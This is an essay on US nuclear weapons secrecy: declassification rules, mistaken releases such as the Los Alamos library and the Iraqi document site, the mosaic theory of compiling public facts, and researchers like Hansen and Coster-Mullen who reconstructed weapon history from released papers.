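The initiative's most lasting product is probably the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that governs Restricted Data, which the department first issued in 1997 and rewrote in 2018. Under these rules, officials may not keep information secret to hide a crime or an error, to avoid embarrassment, or to hold back facts that concern only health or the environment. The rules also make openness the default for the dates of nuclear tests, total stocks of fissile material and types of radioactive waste, which covers much of what O'Leary had to fight for.

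The department must declassify a fact, by deciding that it no longer needs protection, before reviewers can release the documents that contain it. The director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security makes that decision, together with the Defense Department if the fact has mainly military uses. The director applies the same criteria that the department uses to classify new information, but the rule that significant doubt counts against secrecy is worded to cover only new information. The reversed burden of proof that the National Research Council wanted is therefore only partly in place.

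A fact can be considered for declassification in several ways. The department must review its classification guides at least every five years, and employees with access to secrets can formally challenge a classification. Any member of the public can also propose a declassification in writing, without giving a reason. But the proposal must describe the information, which is difficult for someone without access to it.

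A person can ask the department to review a particular document for declassification. Officials then go through it line by line and remove whatever is still secret. The procedure generally does not cover weapon blueprints and designs, and officials can decline a request if they have reviewed the same information in the past two years. A requester who is refused can appeal within the department, but not to the interagency panel that hears appeals over ordinary classified information.

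In July 2026, the Department of Energy withdrew the expiry rule, under which most of the affected regulations would have expired after one year and the classification rules after five. The department explained that such rules help protect its staff, facilities, materials and information. In the same notice, it wrote that it generally wants to withdraw any regulation that is neither required by law nor critical to the public interest. The companion proposal contains the same expiry dates.

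## Official releases made by mistake

O'Leary's department published information it had chosen to declassify, but officials have also released nuclear information they meant to keep secret, usually because they were trying to open many files quickly. The consequences of an accidental release depend mostly on what information got out and how many people could copy it before anyone noticed.

### The Los Alamos library

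Between 1971 and 1976 a government programme declassified nearly 1.5 million documents. *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes mistaken declassifications at a library in Los Alamos. The programme took many shortcuts, and no single group did the whole review. Some reviewers had no expertise in classification, and others did not understand the subject of the reports they reviewed.

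One very sensitive document was available to the public from July 1975 until May 1979. Visitors could find it in the library's public section, and others could request it. Dimitri Rotow, a former Harvard student who had also tried designing bombs on paper, usually gets credit for finding it. The discovery was awkward for the government, which was in court defending its injunction against *The Progressive*.

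The library could remove the documents from its shelves immediately, but retrieving any copies was harder. According to GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979), the Department of Energy's efforts did not seem designed to recover one highly sensitive document quickly. Lists of the reports had been available, and people could have obtained the documents through other libraries run by the department or its contractors. Nobody had recorded who read or copied the most sensitive document.

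When officials rechecked one group of documents, they found that about 6 percent should have stayed secret. At that rate, the whole programme would have released about 90,000 secret documents, but officials may have started with a group they already suspected. An expert involved in the review called the release of one document the most serious security breach since the Second World War. Whether it was that serious depends on whether a foreign government found the document, which the auditors could not establish. They were more certain that the mistakes came from untrained reviewers hurrying through so many papers, and they thought the department should have predicted them.

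### Old files and the Kyl-Lott amendments

Officials made much the same mistake in the 1990s, when President Clinton ordered agencies to open most of their historical files. The Department of Energy (1999) audited about 948,000 pages that other agencies had declassified. It found nuclear secrets in documents totalling about 14,890 pages, including some weapon design information and test results from the late 1950s and early 1960s. Many of these documents still carried the correct secrecy markings, so a reviewer with no knowledge of physics could have caught them by reading the markings.

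Congress had already responded in October 1998 with the first of the Kyl-Lott amendments. It bars agencies from declassifying historical records in bulk unless someone has checked them page by page for nuclear secrets or officials have determined that they are highly unlikely to contain any. The department trained more than 860 reviewers from other agencies and sent its own staff to the National Archives to recheck files. By late 1999, its 44 people there had stopped the release of about 2,250 documents, some 22,500 pages, that other agencies had wrongly declassified.

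The rechecking of files that were already open went on for years, and the department regularly reported the results to Congress.

| Period or report | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Report described in January 2006 | More than 150,000 | 115 |
| Report described in July 2006 | More than 2.5 million | 9 |
| Report of August 2006 | More than 465,000 | 736 |
| Total from 1999 to mid-2006, before the August report | More than 204 million | 6,640 |

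Burr (2006) compiled the totals in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* from the reports to Congress and the department's cost figures. The 6,640 withdrawn pages came from 2,766 documents. Of these pages, 2,314 contained Restricted Data and 4,326 contained Formerly Restricted Data, the category for military matters such as where weapons are stored. The review cost $21.7 million, or about $3,300 per withdrawn page. Reviewers examined about 31,000 pages for each one they found with either kind of data, and about 88,000 for each one with Restricted Data.

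The 14,890 pages in the first audit do not fit these totals, apparently because the department first counted whole documents and later counted only the pages containing secrets. The average is also misleading because the mistakes were spread unevenly. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that reviewers found nine pages containing secrets in 2.5 million, then 736 in fewer than half a million. The secrets were probably concentrated in a few collections, so a review that started with the likeliest boxes could have found most of them for much less money.

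Most of the material the reviewers withdrew had little to do with building a bomb. The most common subject was the location of old weapon storage depots, although some pages concerned design, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (2006). Government Executive's *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (2002) described papers withdrawn a few years earlier that also covered the Navy's nuclear propulsion systems.

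Aftergood argued that an error rate of nine pages in 2.5 million was about as good as anyone could reasonably achieve, and that trying to remove every risk was a poor use of reviewers. In 2001 he had complained that Congress wanted to prevent disclosures "without looking at how much nonsense is classified". The number of pages is a poor measure of the harm, since one page on design could matter more than a thousand on depots. But that is also a reason to concentrate on design, which the review did not do. Cost was a minor objection, since the review took less than $3 million a year, a small part of the department's spending on secrecy.

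Burr thought the search for design information was understandable, though he doubted that a foreign government would have looked through so many boxes for it. He objected more to what officials considered secret. In the same years, Pentagon reviewers blacked out Cold War figures for the number of American missiles, although defence secretaries had published them in their annual reports at the time. After the National Security Archive protested, the Pentagon released one set of these figures again in September 2006.

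The page-by-page rule still applies, though Congress moved it to another part of federal law in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* requires the Secretary of Energy to report newly discovered mistakes every even-numbered year.

### The captured Iraqi documents

In March 2006 the Bush administration opened a website for documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress had pressed for the site, hoping that public access to papers from some 48,000 boxes would help people understand the danger Saddam Hussein had posed (Broad, 2006, *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*, *New York Times*). About a dozen of the documents worried nuclear experts because they described Iraq's secret nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War.

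Scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained about the papers in October, and officials quickly removed two of them. The rest of the site stayed up for another two weeks. *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* (Cornwell, 2006) reports that the site closed only after the *Times* asked the office of the director of national intelligence about the complaints, one of which came from the UN's nuclear watchdog. The office said it would review the material to make sure it was "appropriate for public viewing".

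The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* points out that the government had reviewed and cleared the Iraqi papers before posting them. Officials had decided that they were safe, but people who knew more about weapons disagreed. Sending the nuclear papers to the weapons laboratories first might have prevented the mistake. A better filing system would not have, because the papers had not been misfiled.

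Iraq never finished a nuclear weapon, so its papers on the site recorded the work of scientists who did not yet know whether their answers were right. Headlines such as the Los Angeles Times' *Website said to have A-bomb directions* (2006) therefore overstated what the site contained. The papers could still have saved a new programme some effort, since the Iraqis had spent years on problems that any beginner would face.

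### The list of civilian nuclear sites

In 2009 the United States mistakenly published a draft declaration of its civilian nuclear sites and activities, which contained no weapon design information. It had prepared the 266-page document for the IAEA, and the White House sent it to Congress in May. The draft carried the label "highly confidential safeguards sensitive". On May 6 a clerk of the House of Representatives passed it to the Government Printing Office, which printed it and put it on its website.

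At first, neither the printing office nor the House committee named on the cover could explain what had happened, according to Scientific American's *U.S. government accidentally posts nuclear sites online*. The GPO Inspector General later cleared the printers because the clerk had sent the document without restrictions or special instructions, and the printing office relies on its customers to say what is sensitive. This reasoning is partly fair, but anyone who looked at the label might have asked whether the document should be published.

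The list was more likely to interest a thief than a weapon designer, because it showed where nuclear material and facilities were. The NNSA said that it revealed nothing "of direct national security significance". GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) examined the release for the Speaker of the House and found no damage to national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* notes that none of the sites had needed to increase its security. GAO nevertheless recommended strict new procedures to keep such lists from the public. The recommendation surprised Aftergood, but it is easier to defend than he suggests, since another document released by mistake might contain more harmful information.

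### A warhead in a logo?

A release can also look like a mistake when it probably isn't one. In September 2024, Alex Wellerstein noticed a logo for a piece of engineering software in slides from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The logo seemed to show the inside of a thermonuclear warhead. Officials normally allow only the most basic diagram of such a weapon, so he was astonished that anyone had approved it.

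Wellerstein (2024), in *Did Sandia use a thermonuclear secondary in a product logo?*, concluded that the picture in the logo was almost certainly not released by mistake. It had appeared for years in at least half a dozen presentations, including one given abroad, so it was harder to overlook than a detail in a long report. Any professional reviewer of weapon information would have recognised what it resembled. Officials must therefore have decided that it was harmless, most likely because it did not depict a real design. Wellerstein later found a similar picture in a 2014 article, with a caption that described it as "intentionally simplified".

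He also thought it unlikely that Sandia had drawn a false design to mislead foreign governments. The weapons agencies have historically disliked disinformation because someone may spot the lie and start looking for the truth. Even a wrong picture can help a reader narrow down the possibilities.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, suggested in the comments that the first approval might instead have been a mistake, and that everyone afterwards assumed somebody had cleared the logo. Wellerstein replied that Sandia would surely have changed it once anyone noticed. Podvig's explanation is more plausible than it sounds, given how the clerk and the printers handled the 2009 list, but every later reviewer would have to have missed something conspicuous.

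Whatever the explanation, approving the picture was politically risky. In 1999 the Cox Report had treated a permitted diagram in a booklet for Los Alamos visitors as if the laboratory were giving away secrets. Wellerstein notes that many scandals over leaked secrets involve information that was never secret. Such scandals encourage officials to withhold harmless material, because outsiders can't easily tell it from dangerous material.

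### Why recall rarely works

When officials discover a real mistake, they can withdraw the original document but not the copies people have made. Withdrawal may well have worked for the nuclear papers at the National Archives, which sat in boxes among hundreds of millions of pages and most of which had probably had few readers. It is less likely to work for a file on a website, because anyone who opens the file can save a copy within seconds.

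When the government asks for a technical report back, people can also infer that it matters, even if it had sat unread for years. If a censored version later comes out, a reader who kept the original can compare the two and see exactly which passages officials wanted to hide. Burr's collection includes two versions of a 1964 memorandum on American nuclear forces, one declassified in 1999 and the other in 2006 with different cuts. The numbers missing from the later version were harmless, and readers could find many of them in old public reports. The same kind of comparison would reveal the sensitive passages in a document on weapon design.

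Officials then face the dilemma that Bradbury saw in the Pennsylvania physicists' book, except that here the government wrote the document. They cannot correct an exaggerated newspaper story or reassure the public that a document contains errors. Even former officials tend not to comment. When Wellerstein asked Cheryl Rofer, a chemist who had worked at Los Alamos, about the Sandia logo, she said she never comments on weapon design and that "your guess is as good as mine".

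An official document's authority is the hardest thing to take back after a mistaken release. In its 1999 report, the Department of Energy explained that foreign programmes and terrorist groups often value official papers far more than other sources. Such papers can confirm what designers have learned elsewhere and give them more confidence in an untested weapon, help that the team in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment did not have.

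Withdrawing a document quietly attracts less attention than withdrawing it publicly, and in 2006 officials at first removed only two of the Iraqi papers. But anyone who already has a copy remains free to pass it on, and the withdrawal rarely stays quiet once journalists hear of it. Checking files before release avoids these problems. In 1999 the department's auditors stopped 22,500 pages at the National Archives, so those pages never had to be recalled.

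### Did any of it help a weapon programme?

No public evidence connects any of these releases to a weapon programme, though the evidence is better for some cases than for others. For the 2009 list, investigators could ask the sites whether anything had changed. For the files opened in the 1990s, the Department of Energy's 1999 report found "compelling evidence" in only one case that somebody had obtained and used the information. In that case, a researcher had used material about the presence of American weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s, which had nothing to do with design. This is some reassurance, but the department was far more likely to discover a historian, who would cite the files, than a spy. Aftergood thought the 1999 report mattered more for declassification than for the spread of weapons, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified*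 (2000).

The Iraqi papers were online for weeks in 2006, and anyone could have saved them. A government with its own nuclear physicists would probably have learned little, because the Iraqis had not solved the whole problem. A smaller group might have learned more but would still have lacked fissile material.

The Los Alamos library is the most worrying case because the information was authoritative, concerned thermonuclear weapons, and was available for almost four years. In the *Progressive* case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin concluded that whether the secret had escaped could "only be a matter of conjecture". Few governments could have used the information immediately, since by 1975 only six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and five of them already had the hydrogen bomb. But a government could have copied the report and kept it for later use, and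 the library would have had no record of the visit.

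## When harmless facts are put together

A reviewer can read every page before release and still let out a secret that no single page contains. Suppose a newspaper reports that a submarine's crew has come home, and a shipyard advertises for welders to start the following week. Neither item is secret, but a reader who sees both may work out when the submarine will be out of service. Joining separately harmless facts into something sensitive is called compilation, and the result is called the mosaic effect because a single tile shows little of the picture.

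### The test for a compilation

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for ordinary classified information, defines a compilation as an aggregation of "preexisting unclassified items of information". An official who wants to classify one has to show that:

- the collection reveals an additional association or relationship;
- the individual items do not already reveal it;
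- the relationship itself meets the order's normal standards for secrecy.

Those standards require the information to fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the compilation unclassified. The size of a compilation is therefore not enough to justify classifying it. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not cover a private researcher's notes on public documents.

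The order leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act, which has no separate test for compilations. If someone correctly works out a secret about a weapon from public facts alone, the result could still be Restricted Data under the born secret doctrine.

For a similar reason, the Department of Energy bans employees from collecting only those public articles that contain secrets. Such a collection would reveal that the articles contain secrets, which none of them reveals on its own.

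### Withholding a single piece

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Agencies resisting such requests often rely on the mosaic theory, the argument that they may withhold a harmless piece of information because someone could later combine it with others. This goes further than the rule on compilations because it applies before anyone has compiled anything.

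The leading decision, the Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985), arose from CIA research on controlling human behaviour, not from nuclear weapons work. Between 1953 and 1966 the agency secretly paid for this research, code-named MKULTRA, at some 80 universities and other institutions. In 1977 a lawyer, John Sims, and a doctor, Sidney Wolfe, asked who had done the work. The agency named the 59 institutions that consented to being identified, but withheld the names of the other 21 and of all 185 researchers.

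The justices decided that the researchers were intelligence sources, whom the CIA's director had the power to protect. They let the agency withhold the names of the 21 institutions as well, because a reader who knew the field could often work out from an institution's name who had done its research. They gave the director's judgement "great deference" because he, unlike judges, knew the whole picture. They also thought that merely explaining why a fact had to stay secret might inform a foreign intelligence service. Norris Bradbury had seen the same difficulty in 1946, when he advised against telling the Pennsylvania physicists which passage to cut.

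The case itself was a modest use of the theory, because the CIA could describe the inference it feared and that inference took only one step. But the majority wrote much more broadly that the director could withhold "superficially innocuous information" because it might help an observer identify a source. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the outcome but refused to join the opinion. He pointed out that the agency could have relied on a different exemption, for properly classified information, under which courts check that officials have followed the executive order on classification. The CIA had declassified the names and declined to classify them again. The Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Decides Sims* (1985) called the ruling a "major victory" for the agency.

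### Forty facts

Officials find compilation hard to control because even a small set of facts can be combined in many ways. Forty public facts about a subject form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2) and 9,880 groups of three (40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6). A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each combination would need almost 1,800 hours, or about 44 working weeks.

| Public facts | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
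| 41 | 820 | 10,660 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 |

When 40 facts are already public, releasing one more creates 40 new pairs and 780 new triples, so a reviewer making a careful decision about a single sentence would have to consider 820 combinations. The original 40 facts also form 91,390 groups of four. Real collections are much larger, and nobody has a complete list of what is already public. Reviewers therefore judge documents one at a time, using guides to sensitive subjects, and inevitably miss some combinations.

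Compiling is also difficult because most combinations reveal nothing. If only one of the 9,880 triples mattered, someone checking them in random order would try nearly 5,000 on average before finding it, and would then have to recognise it. Knowledgeable readers do much better because they never consider most of the combinations. They can see that the date of a budget hearing has no bearing on the chemistry of a metal. A compiler needs this judgement far more than a complete set of documents, so the number of combinations is a poor measure of how dangerous a collection is.

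### An argument that is hard to disprove

In 2005 the Yale Law Journal published a study of the mosaic theory by David Pozen, then a law student. Pozen thought the theory was essentially valid. In a passage quoted in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he wrote that combining separate items can produce a mosaic "worth more than the sum of its parts". But he objected to how agencies used the theory and how readily courts accepted it.

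An agency can say that a harmless fact might become dangerous next to some other fact, without saying which one. The person asking for the record cannot refute this because the other fact may be secret, or may not have come out yet. If the judge also defers to the agency, the agency can withhold almost anything. Pozen argued that such claims were unfalsifiable and open to abuse, and that judges should examine them more closely than precedent suggested. In WNYC Studios' radio piece *Sum of its parts*, he discussed why the theory is especially prone to abuse.

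Agencies had begun to use the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a trend Just Security also describes. Jaffer (2010) pointed out in *The Mosaic Theory* that hardly anyone disputes the theory as a description of how information works, but the government usually offers it as an argument for keeping something secret.

The government also has a serious case for withholding such facts. Foreign intelligence services employ people to piece together public information, as American agencies do. Judge Williams recounted in a later appeals court opinion that William Webster, the director of the FBI, wrote about the problem in 1982 and described a test that the bureau called "Operation Mosaic". Officials who know the related secrets can spot a dangerous connection that a judge would miss. Releasing a fact is also irreversible, while an agency that withholds one can still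 release it later.

These are good reasons not to explain a refusal in public, but weaker reasons not to explain it to a judge, who can read a secret statement in private. Courts could ask agencies to describe the harm and identify a particular relationship that the record would help to reveal, which is roughly what the executive order already requires for a compilation. The CIA could have met that standard in *Sims*. An agency would fail, probably rightly, if it could say only that a fact might fit into some unknown mosaic.

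Claims about weapon design are also easier to test than most. Officials can give public information to capable people who do not know the secret and see what they work out. Livermore did this in the Nth Country Experiment, but it took three years, and few agencies would spend that long on one question.

### Chuck Hansen's archive

Chuck Hansen, the programmer whose letter ended the *Progressive* case in 1979, spent three decades requesting documents from the armed forces, the weapons laboratories and other agencies. McLellan (2003), in *Chuck Hansen, 55; Unearthed Files on Nuclear Weapons in U.S.*, reports that he received 10,000 to 50,000 pages by mail each year. The documents filled ten cabinets in his garage and much of his house in Sunnyvale, California. He did the research in his spare time until 1995, then full time, and his earnings from it roughly paid for the photocopies.

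Hansen published a history of American nuclear weapons in 1988. By the mid-1990s he had so much material, some 2,600 pages and 345 photographs, that he put the next instalment on a CD-ROM. When sources disagreed, he compared them closely. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission had told the public that its early tests were going well, but the documents Hansen obtained recorded many disappointments. The historian Richard Rhodes, who consulted him, said that this "almost microscopic process" yielded more than any one document could.

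Officials sent Hansen the papers but later worried about what he was doing with them. According to Rhodes, the FBI visited him more than once. One of his requests set off an FBI investigation, according to Secrecy News (2003), because the government wrongly believed he could not have learned of the document legitimately. He had probably seen a reference to it, since anyone who reads that many released papers will come across mentions of others.

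Rhodes defended Hansen by saying that he found only what was legally declassified and that the real secrets were still protected. This defends him against a charge of theft, but a compilation can reveal more than its parts even if every part was legally declassified. Hansen did not seem to worry much about whether his work might help another country build weapons. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the notice in *Secrecy News*, had the impression that he considered this "somebody else's problem". Historians relied on his work, and the novelist Tom Clancy used it for his 1991 thriller *The Sum of All Fears*. After Hansen's death in 2003, the files were due to go to the National Security Archive, which had asked for them.

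### The truck driver and the bombs of 1945

John Coster-Mullen had no technical degree. He left university when he could not follow calculus, worked for thirty years as a photographer, often in factories, and then drove trucks at night. MPR News' *North Korea designed a nuke. So did this truck driver* (2017) dates his project to 1993, when he planned to sell small models of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, with a brochure, for the fiftieth anniversary of the bombings. He never sold a model, but the brochure grew into a 431-page book.

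*In Memoriam* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that Coster-Mullen worked on the subject for nearly 30 years and never finalised the book. He printed it himself and added to it whenever he learned something new. He read declassified papers, studied photographs, measured museum exhibits and went to veterans' reunions, where he met machinists and engineers whom nobody had interviewed before. His years of photographing factories helped him understand what they told him.

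Coster-Mullen's sources often contradicted one another, sometimes on significant points. Published accounts of the 1945 bombs had repeated one error for decades. One veteran told him about the error, but another who had worked on the same bomb remembered it differently. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Coster-Mullen’s Interview* (2017), the second veteran had earlier noticed that a well-known book differed from his own memory, and had assumed that its author had better information. Shortly before he died, he reconsidered and agreed with the correction.

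Wellerstein at first treated the correction as speculation. Years later he found a document that convinced him, and sent it to Coster-Mullen, who added it to the book. The government had declassified the document more than a decade before the first veteran spoke up. Most people writing about the bombs had either not read it or not seen what it implied.

In 1995, Coster-Mullen asked officials for part of the Manhattan Project's internal history. The reply took seven years and three months and included many blank pages. By then, he said, he had found the missing information in other papers the government had released. People involved in declassification told him that reviewers looked for code words and tended to let a document through if they found none.

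In 2005 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, scanned some of Coster-Mullen's drawings and e-mailed them to the laboratory. According to Coster-Mullen, the laboratory called Agnew at once and told him to purge his computer because the drawings were classified. This does not prove that the drawings were accurate, and retired weapon designers whom NPR contacted in 2017 would not comment on them publicly. There is no public record of an attempt to stop the book.

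A former head of a weapons division accused Coster-Mullen of violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He answered that the government had let the secrets out decades earlier. He also argued that the bombs were useless without fissile material, and that anyone able to obtain it would already know how to design something better. His answer is reasonable for experienced weapon states but less convincing for beginners, whom the National Research Council had in mind in 1995 when it advised keeping even obsolete designs secret.

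Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, told NPR that if a truck driver could roughly replicate a nuclear weapon, there was "nothing mysterious about them". Coster-Mullen's book is better evidence for Wellerstein's more cautious point that far more information is public than most people realise. Coster-Mullen reconstructed bombs that had already worked, so he never had to calculate whether a new design would explode. He also relied on more than documents. He liked to say that nobody had leaked anything to him, but his best-known correction began with a veteran's private remark, and a few insiders reacted to drawings he sent them.

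### What cheap searching changes

Hansen waited for documents to arrive by post, and Coster-Mullen drove to reunions. Secrecy has always depended partly on how tedious this kind of research is, although it isn't part of any rule. Officials could release thousands of dull pages, expecting almost nobody to read them all.

Software that can search, read and compare text removes much of the work. It can go through all 9,880 triples in the example, and its users don't need Hansen's patience. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that people once had to request much of the public information about civilian nuclear facilities and piece it together by hand, whereas an AI system can collect and combine it quickly. The workshops dealt with theft and sabotage and deliberately avoided weapon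 design, which participants could not have assessed without classified information. The forum calls its findings preliminary. But facts combine in the same way in facility security and weapon design, whatever the size of the effect on a weapon designer.

Agencies could use the same tools to check a document against everything already public before releasing it. The software would need access to the secrets to identify which results mattered, so it would have to run on a classified system. The check would also be out of date as soon as somebody published something new.

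Faster searching does not make the sources more accurate. Suppose 4 of the 40 public facts are wrong and nobody knows which. Then 2,740 of the 9,880 triples, or about 28 percent, contain at least one error. A reconstruction that uses ten of the facts, picked at random, has about a 70 percent chance of including an error. Calculation can show that a claim breaks the laws of physics, but it can't show which of two workable accounts describes what somebody built.

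Counting sources doesn't help much either, because writers copy from one another. For decades, a program that accepted the majority account would have repeated, with high confidence, the mistake that Coster-Mullen corrected. One overlooked document contradicted that account, and the program would have had to give it more weight than all the others.

Official silence makes such mistakes last longer, because the people who know better are not allowed to correct them. The public record also has gaps, because reviewers delete passages and some things were never written down. A gap can be a clue, as it was for Georgii Flerov when American journals stopped publishing on fission, but he could infer from it only that there was a secret. Coster-Mullen filled one such gap by asking people who had worked on the bombs, almost none of whom are still alive.

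## What secrecy still protects in advanced designs

The two bombs that Coster-Mullen reconstructed were so large that only a heavy bomber could carry them, and their designers needed little more from them than a large explosion. A modern warhead has to fit on a missile, use little fissile material, survive a fire or a plane crash without a nuclear explosion, and go off only when someone with the authority orders it. Most are also thermonuclear. Much less is public about how designers meet these requirements, and experts disagree over whether the remaining secrecy slows anyone down.

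### Why a first bomb is the easier case

A designer who is unsure how a device will behave can leave a wide margin for error if the device can be heavy, wasteful and unpredictable. Each added requirement reduces that margin. The requirements also compete, since making a weapon lighter may make it less safe. Success is also harder to demonstrate, because one explosion shows that a crude bomb works but reveals little about how a weapon will behave in every kind of accident.

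Thermonuclear weapons add another difficulty, because the designer has to predict what happens under conditions that only a nuclear explosion fully creates. The Livermore team was willing to stand by its untested fission design but believed it could not produce a credible thermonuclear design without a test.

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) makes a similar distinction. Its committee thought that countries could develop rudimentary fission weapons without testing, and more advanced ones if somebody gave them a design that had already passed a test. A stolen secret therefore mainly saves calculation on a first bomb, but on an advanced weapon it could replace tests that the country is unable or unwilling to carry out.

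Having a tested design does not give a country the means to build it. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced in November that the United States could again produce a specialised material for its weapons. The country had designed those weapons but had been unable to produce the material for two decades. The gap doesn't prove that anyone forgot how to make it, since production can also lapse because nobody needs the product.

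### The protected areas

Officials openly acknowledge that all the main protected areas exist, and they release some general facts about each.

| Protected area | What the public may know |
|---|---|
| Detailed thermonuclear design | That a fission explosion sets off fusion |
| Miniaturisation | That missile warheads are far smaller than the bombs of 1945 |
| Safety features | That weapons have features to make accidents less likely and less harmful |
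| Use control | That weapons have systems to prevent unauthorised use |
| Test data | The date, place and approximate yield of American tests |
| Computer codes | That the laboratories use them to predict how weapons will perform |

Several of these distinctions come from *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* in the Code of Federal Regulations (the initials stand for Restricted Data and two related categories). For example, officials presume that the use of safety features is public but that exploitable weaknesses are secret.

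Quist points out that outsiders can discover laws of nature but not a government's plans. So able scientists anywhere may work out the physics of thermonuclear weapons, but they are unlikely to deduce the details of an American use-control system, which a thief or saboteur might exploit.

*Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), a Department of Energy order of August 5, gives the official reason for keeping complete designs and the codes behind them secret. Such information could let another country build a credible weapon based on a proven American one, "without nuclear testing or with minimal research and development". The same order abolished Sigma 18, a label that had restricted complete designs and codes to people with a specific need for them. This did not make the information public, because it is still Restricted Data and readers still need a clearance and a reason to see it.

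Three such labels remain. According to the Department of Defense, Sigma 14 covers weaknesses that could allow unauthorised use, and Sigma 15 covers the design of use-control systems. Sigma 20 covers certain "crude, simple, or innovative" improvised devices, according to a definition collected by the Federation of American Scientists. The narrow core of information that the National Research Council wanted strictly guarded in 1995 therefore covers some of the simplest weapons as well as the most advanced.

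### From fission to fusion

If secrecy about thermonuclear weapons were a serious obstacle, countries should have taken a long time to get from a fission bomb to a thermonuclear one. Most of the dates below come from *Nuclear Proliferation (1949-Present)*, a history by the Department of Energy's history office that the department's technical information office, OSTI, hosts online.

| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Years between |
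|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

France is an exception to the pattern in the first four rows, where each country seems to have learned faster than the one before, perhaps because more had leaked out. France tested its fission bomb four years before China and its thermonuclear bomb a year after China, even though French physicists could read at least as much foreign literature as Chinese physicists could.

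The dates are also open to argument. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, counts a test on December 28, 1966 as China's first thermonuclear test, which cuts China's interval to 2.2 years. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb that used some fusion to increase its yield. Counting that test as thermonuclear would cut the Soviet interval to four years.

The starting points are a bigger problem, because countries did not necessarily begin work on a hydrogen bomb when they first tested a fission weapon. President Truman did not order an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb until March 1950, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb two years and eight months later, about as long as China's interval in the table. The British cabinet decided to build thermonuclear weapons in July 1954, and Britain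 had one a little over three years later. China set up a separate group to study the problem in December 1960, almost four years before its first fission test. By this measure, China took about six years and was the slowest of the three.

Espionage may have made Soviet physicists seem slower at thermonuclear design than they were. According to the history hosted by OSTI, spying brought the first Soviet fission bomb forward by an estimated one or two years. An earlier fission test makes the wait for a thermonuclear weapon look longer. Countries also differed in how many tests they could afford and how urgently their leaders wanted a thermonuclear weapon.

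### What China could read

Under a 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union was to supply China with a model of an atomic bomb and technical data, but in June 1959 it told Beijing that it would not. Liu Jie, the minister in charge, had already questioned the leader of the Soviet experts about hydrogen bombs and received no satisfactory answer. He concluded that China would have to work out the theory itself and could not wait until it had built its first fission bomb. He and his deputy set up a group for this work, which grew to nearly 40 people.

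In 1964 and 1965, under pressure from the government, the weapon designers also searched foreign publications for help. They got special permission to borrow newspapers from the Beijing library, including every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945. Zhang reports that the team found one useful sentence in them, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Edward Teller's but did not describe the idea.

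American secrecy had therefore worked, in that twenty years of newspapers revealed almost nothing. It did not prevent the weapon, because the Chinese designers found a workable approach anyway and tested it within about two years of the newspaper search. In November 1964 Liu had told Premier Zhou Enlai that it would take three to five years, and Zhou thought five years was too long. Nobody knows how much sooner China would have succeeded if the newspapers had printed more.

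Zhang concludes that China built the bomb without foreign help, but he also reports that the designers at one stage started from a Soviet design, which they obtained by a route that is still unknown. They spent about a year on it before deciding that it would not lead to a hydrogen bomb, so this foreign information may have delayed them. Zhang also relies heavily on Chinese memoirs and blogs, whose writers have reason to be proud of doing it alone.

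### What test data and codes are worth

A weapon code is a computer program that calculates how a design will behave. Outsiders can write one, since much of the physics is in textbooks, but they cannot easily check its answers. Weapon laboratories compare their codes with measurements from real explosions and correct the codes where the two disagree. A code checked this way lets designers predict the behaviour of weapons similar to those already tested.

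Without new tests, confidence in a weapon design falls as it departs from designs already tested. A 2012 National Research Council study found that under a test ban, a country can confidently deploy only weapons within the range of what it has tested. The French government said it could not guarantee even identical copies of its existing warheads without testing, so it based their replacements on a deliberately robust concept validated in its last series of tests.

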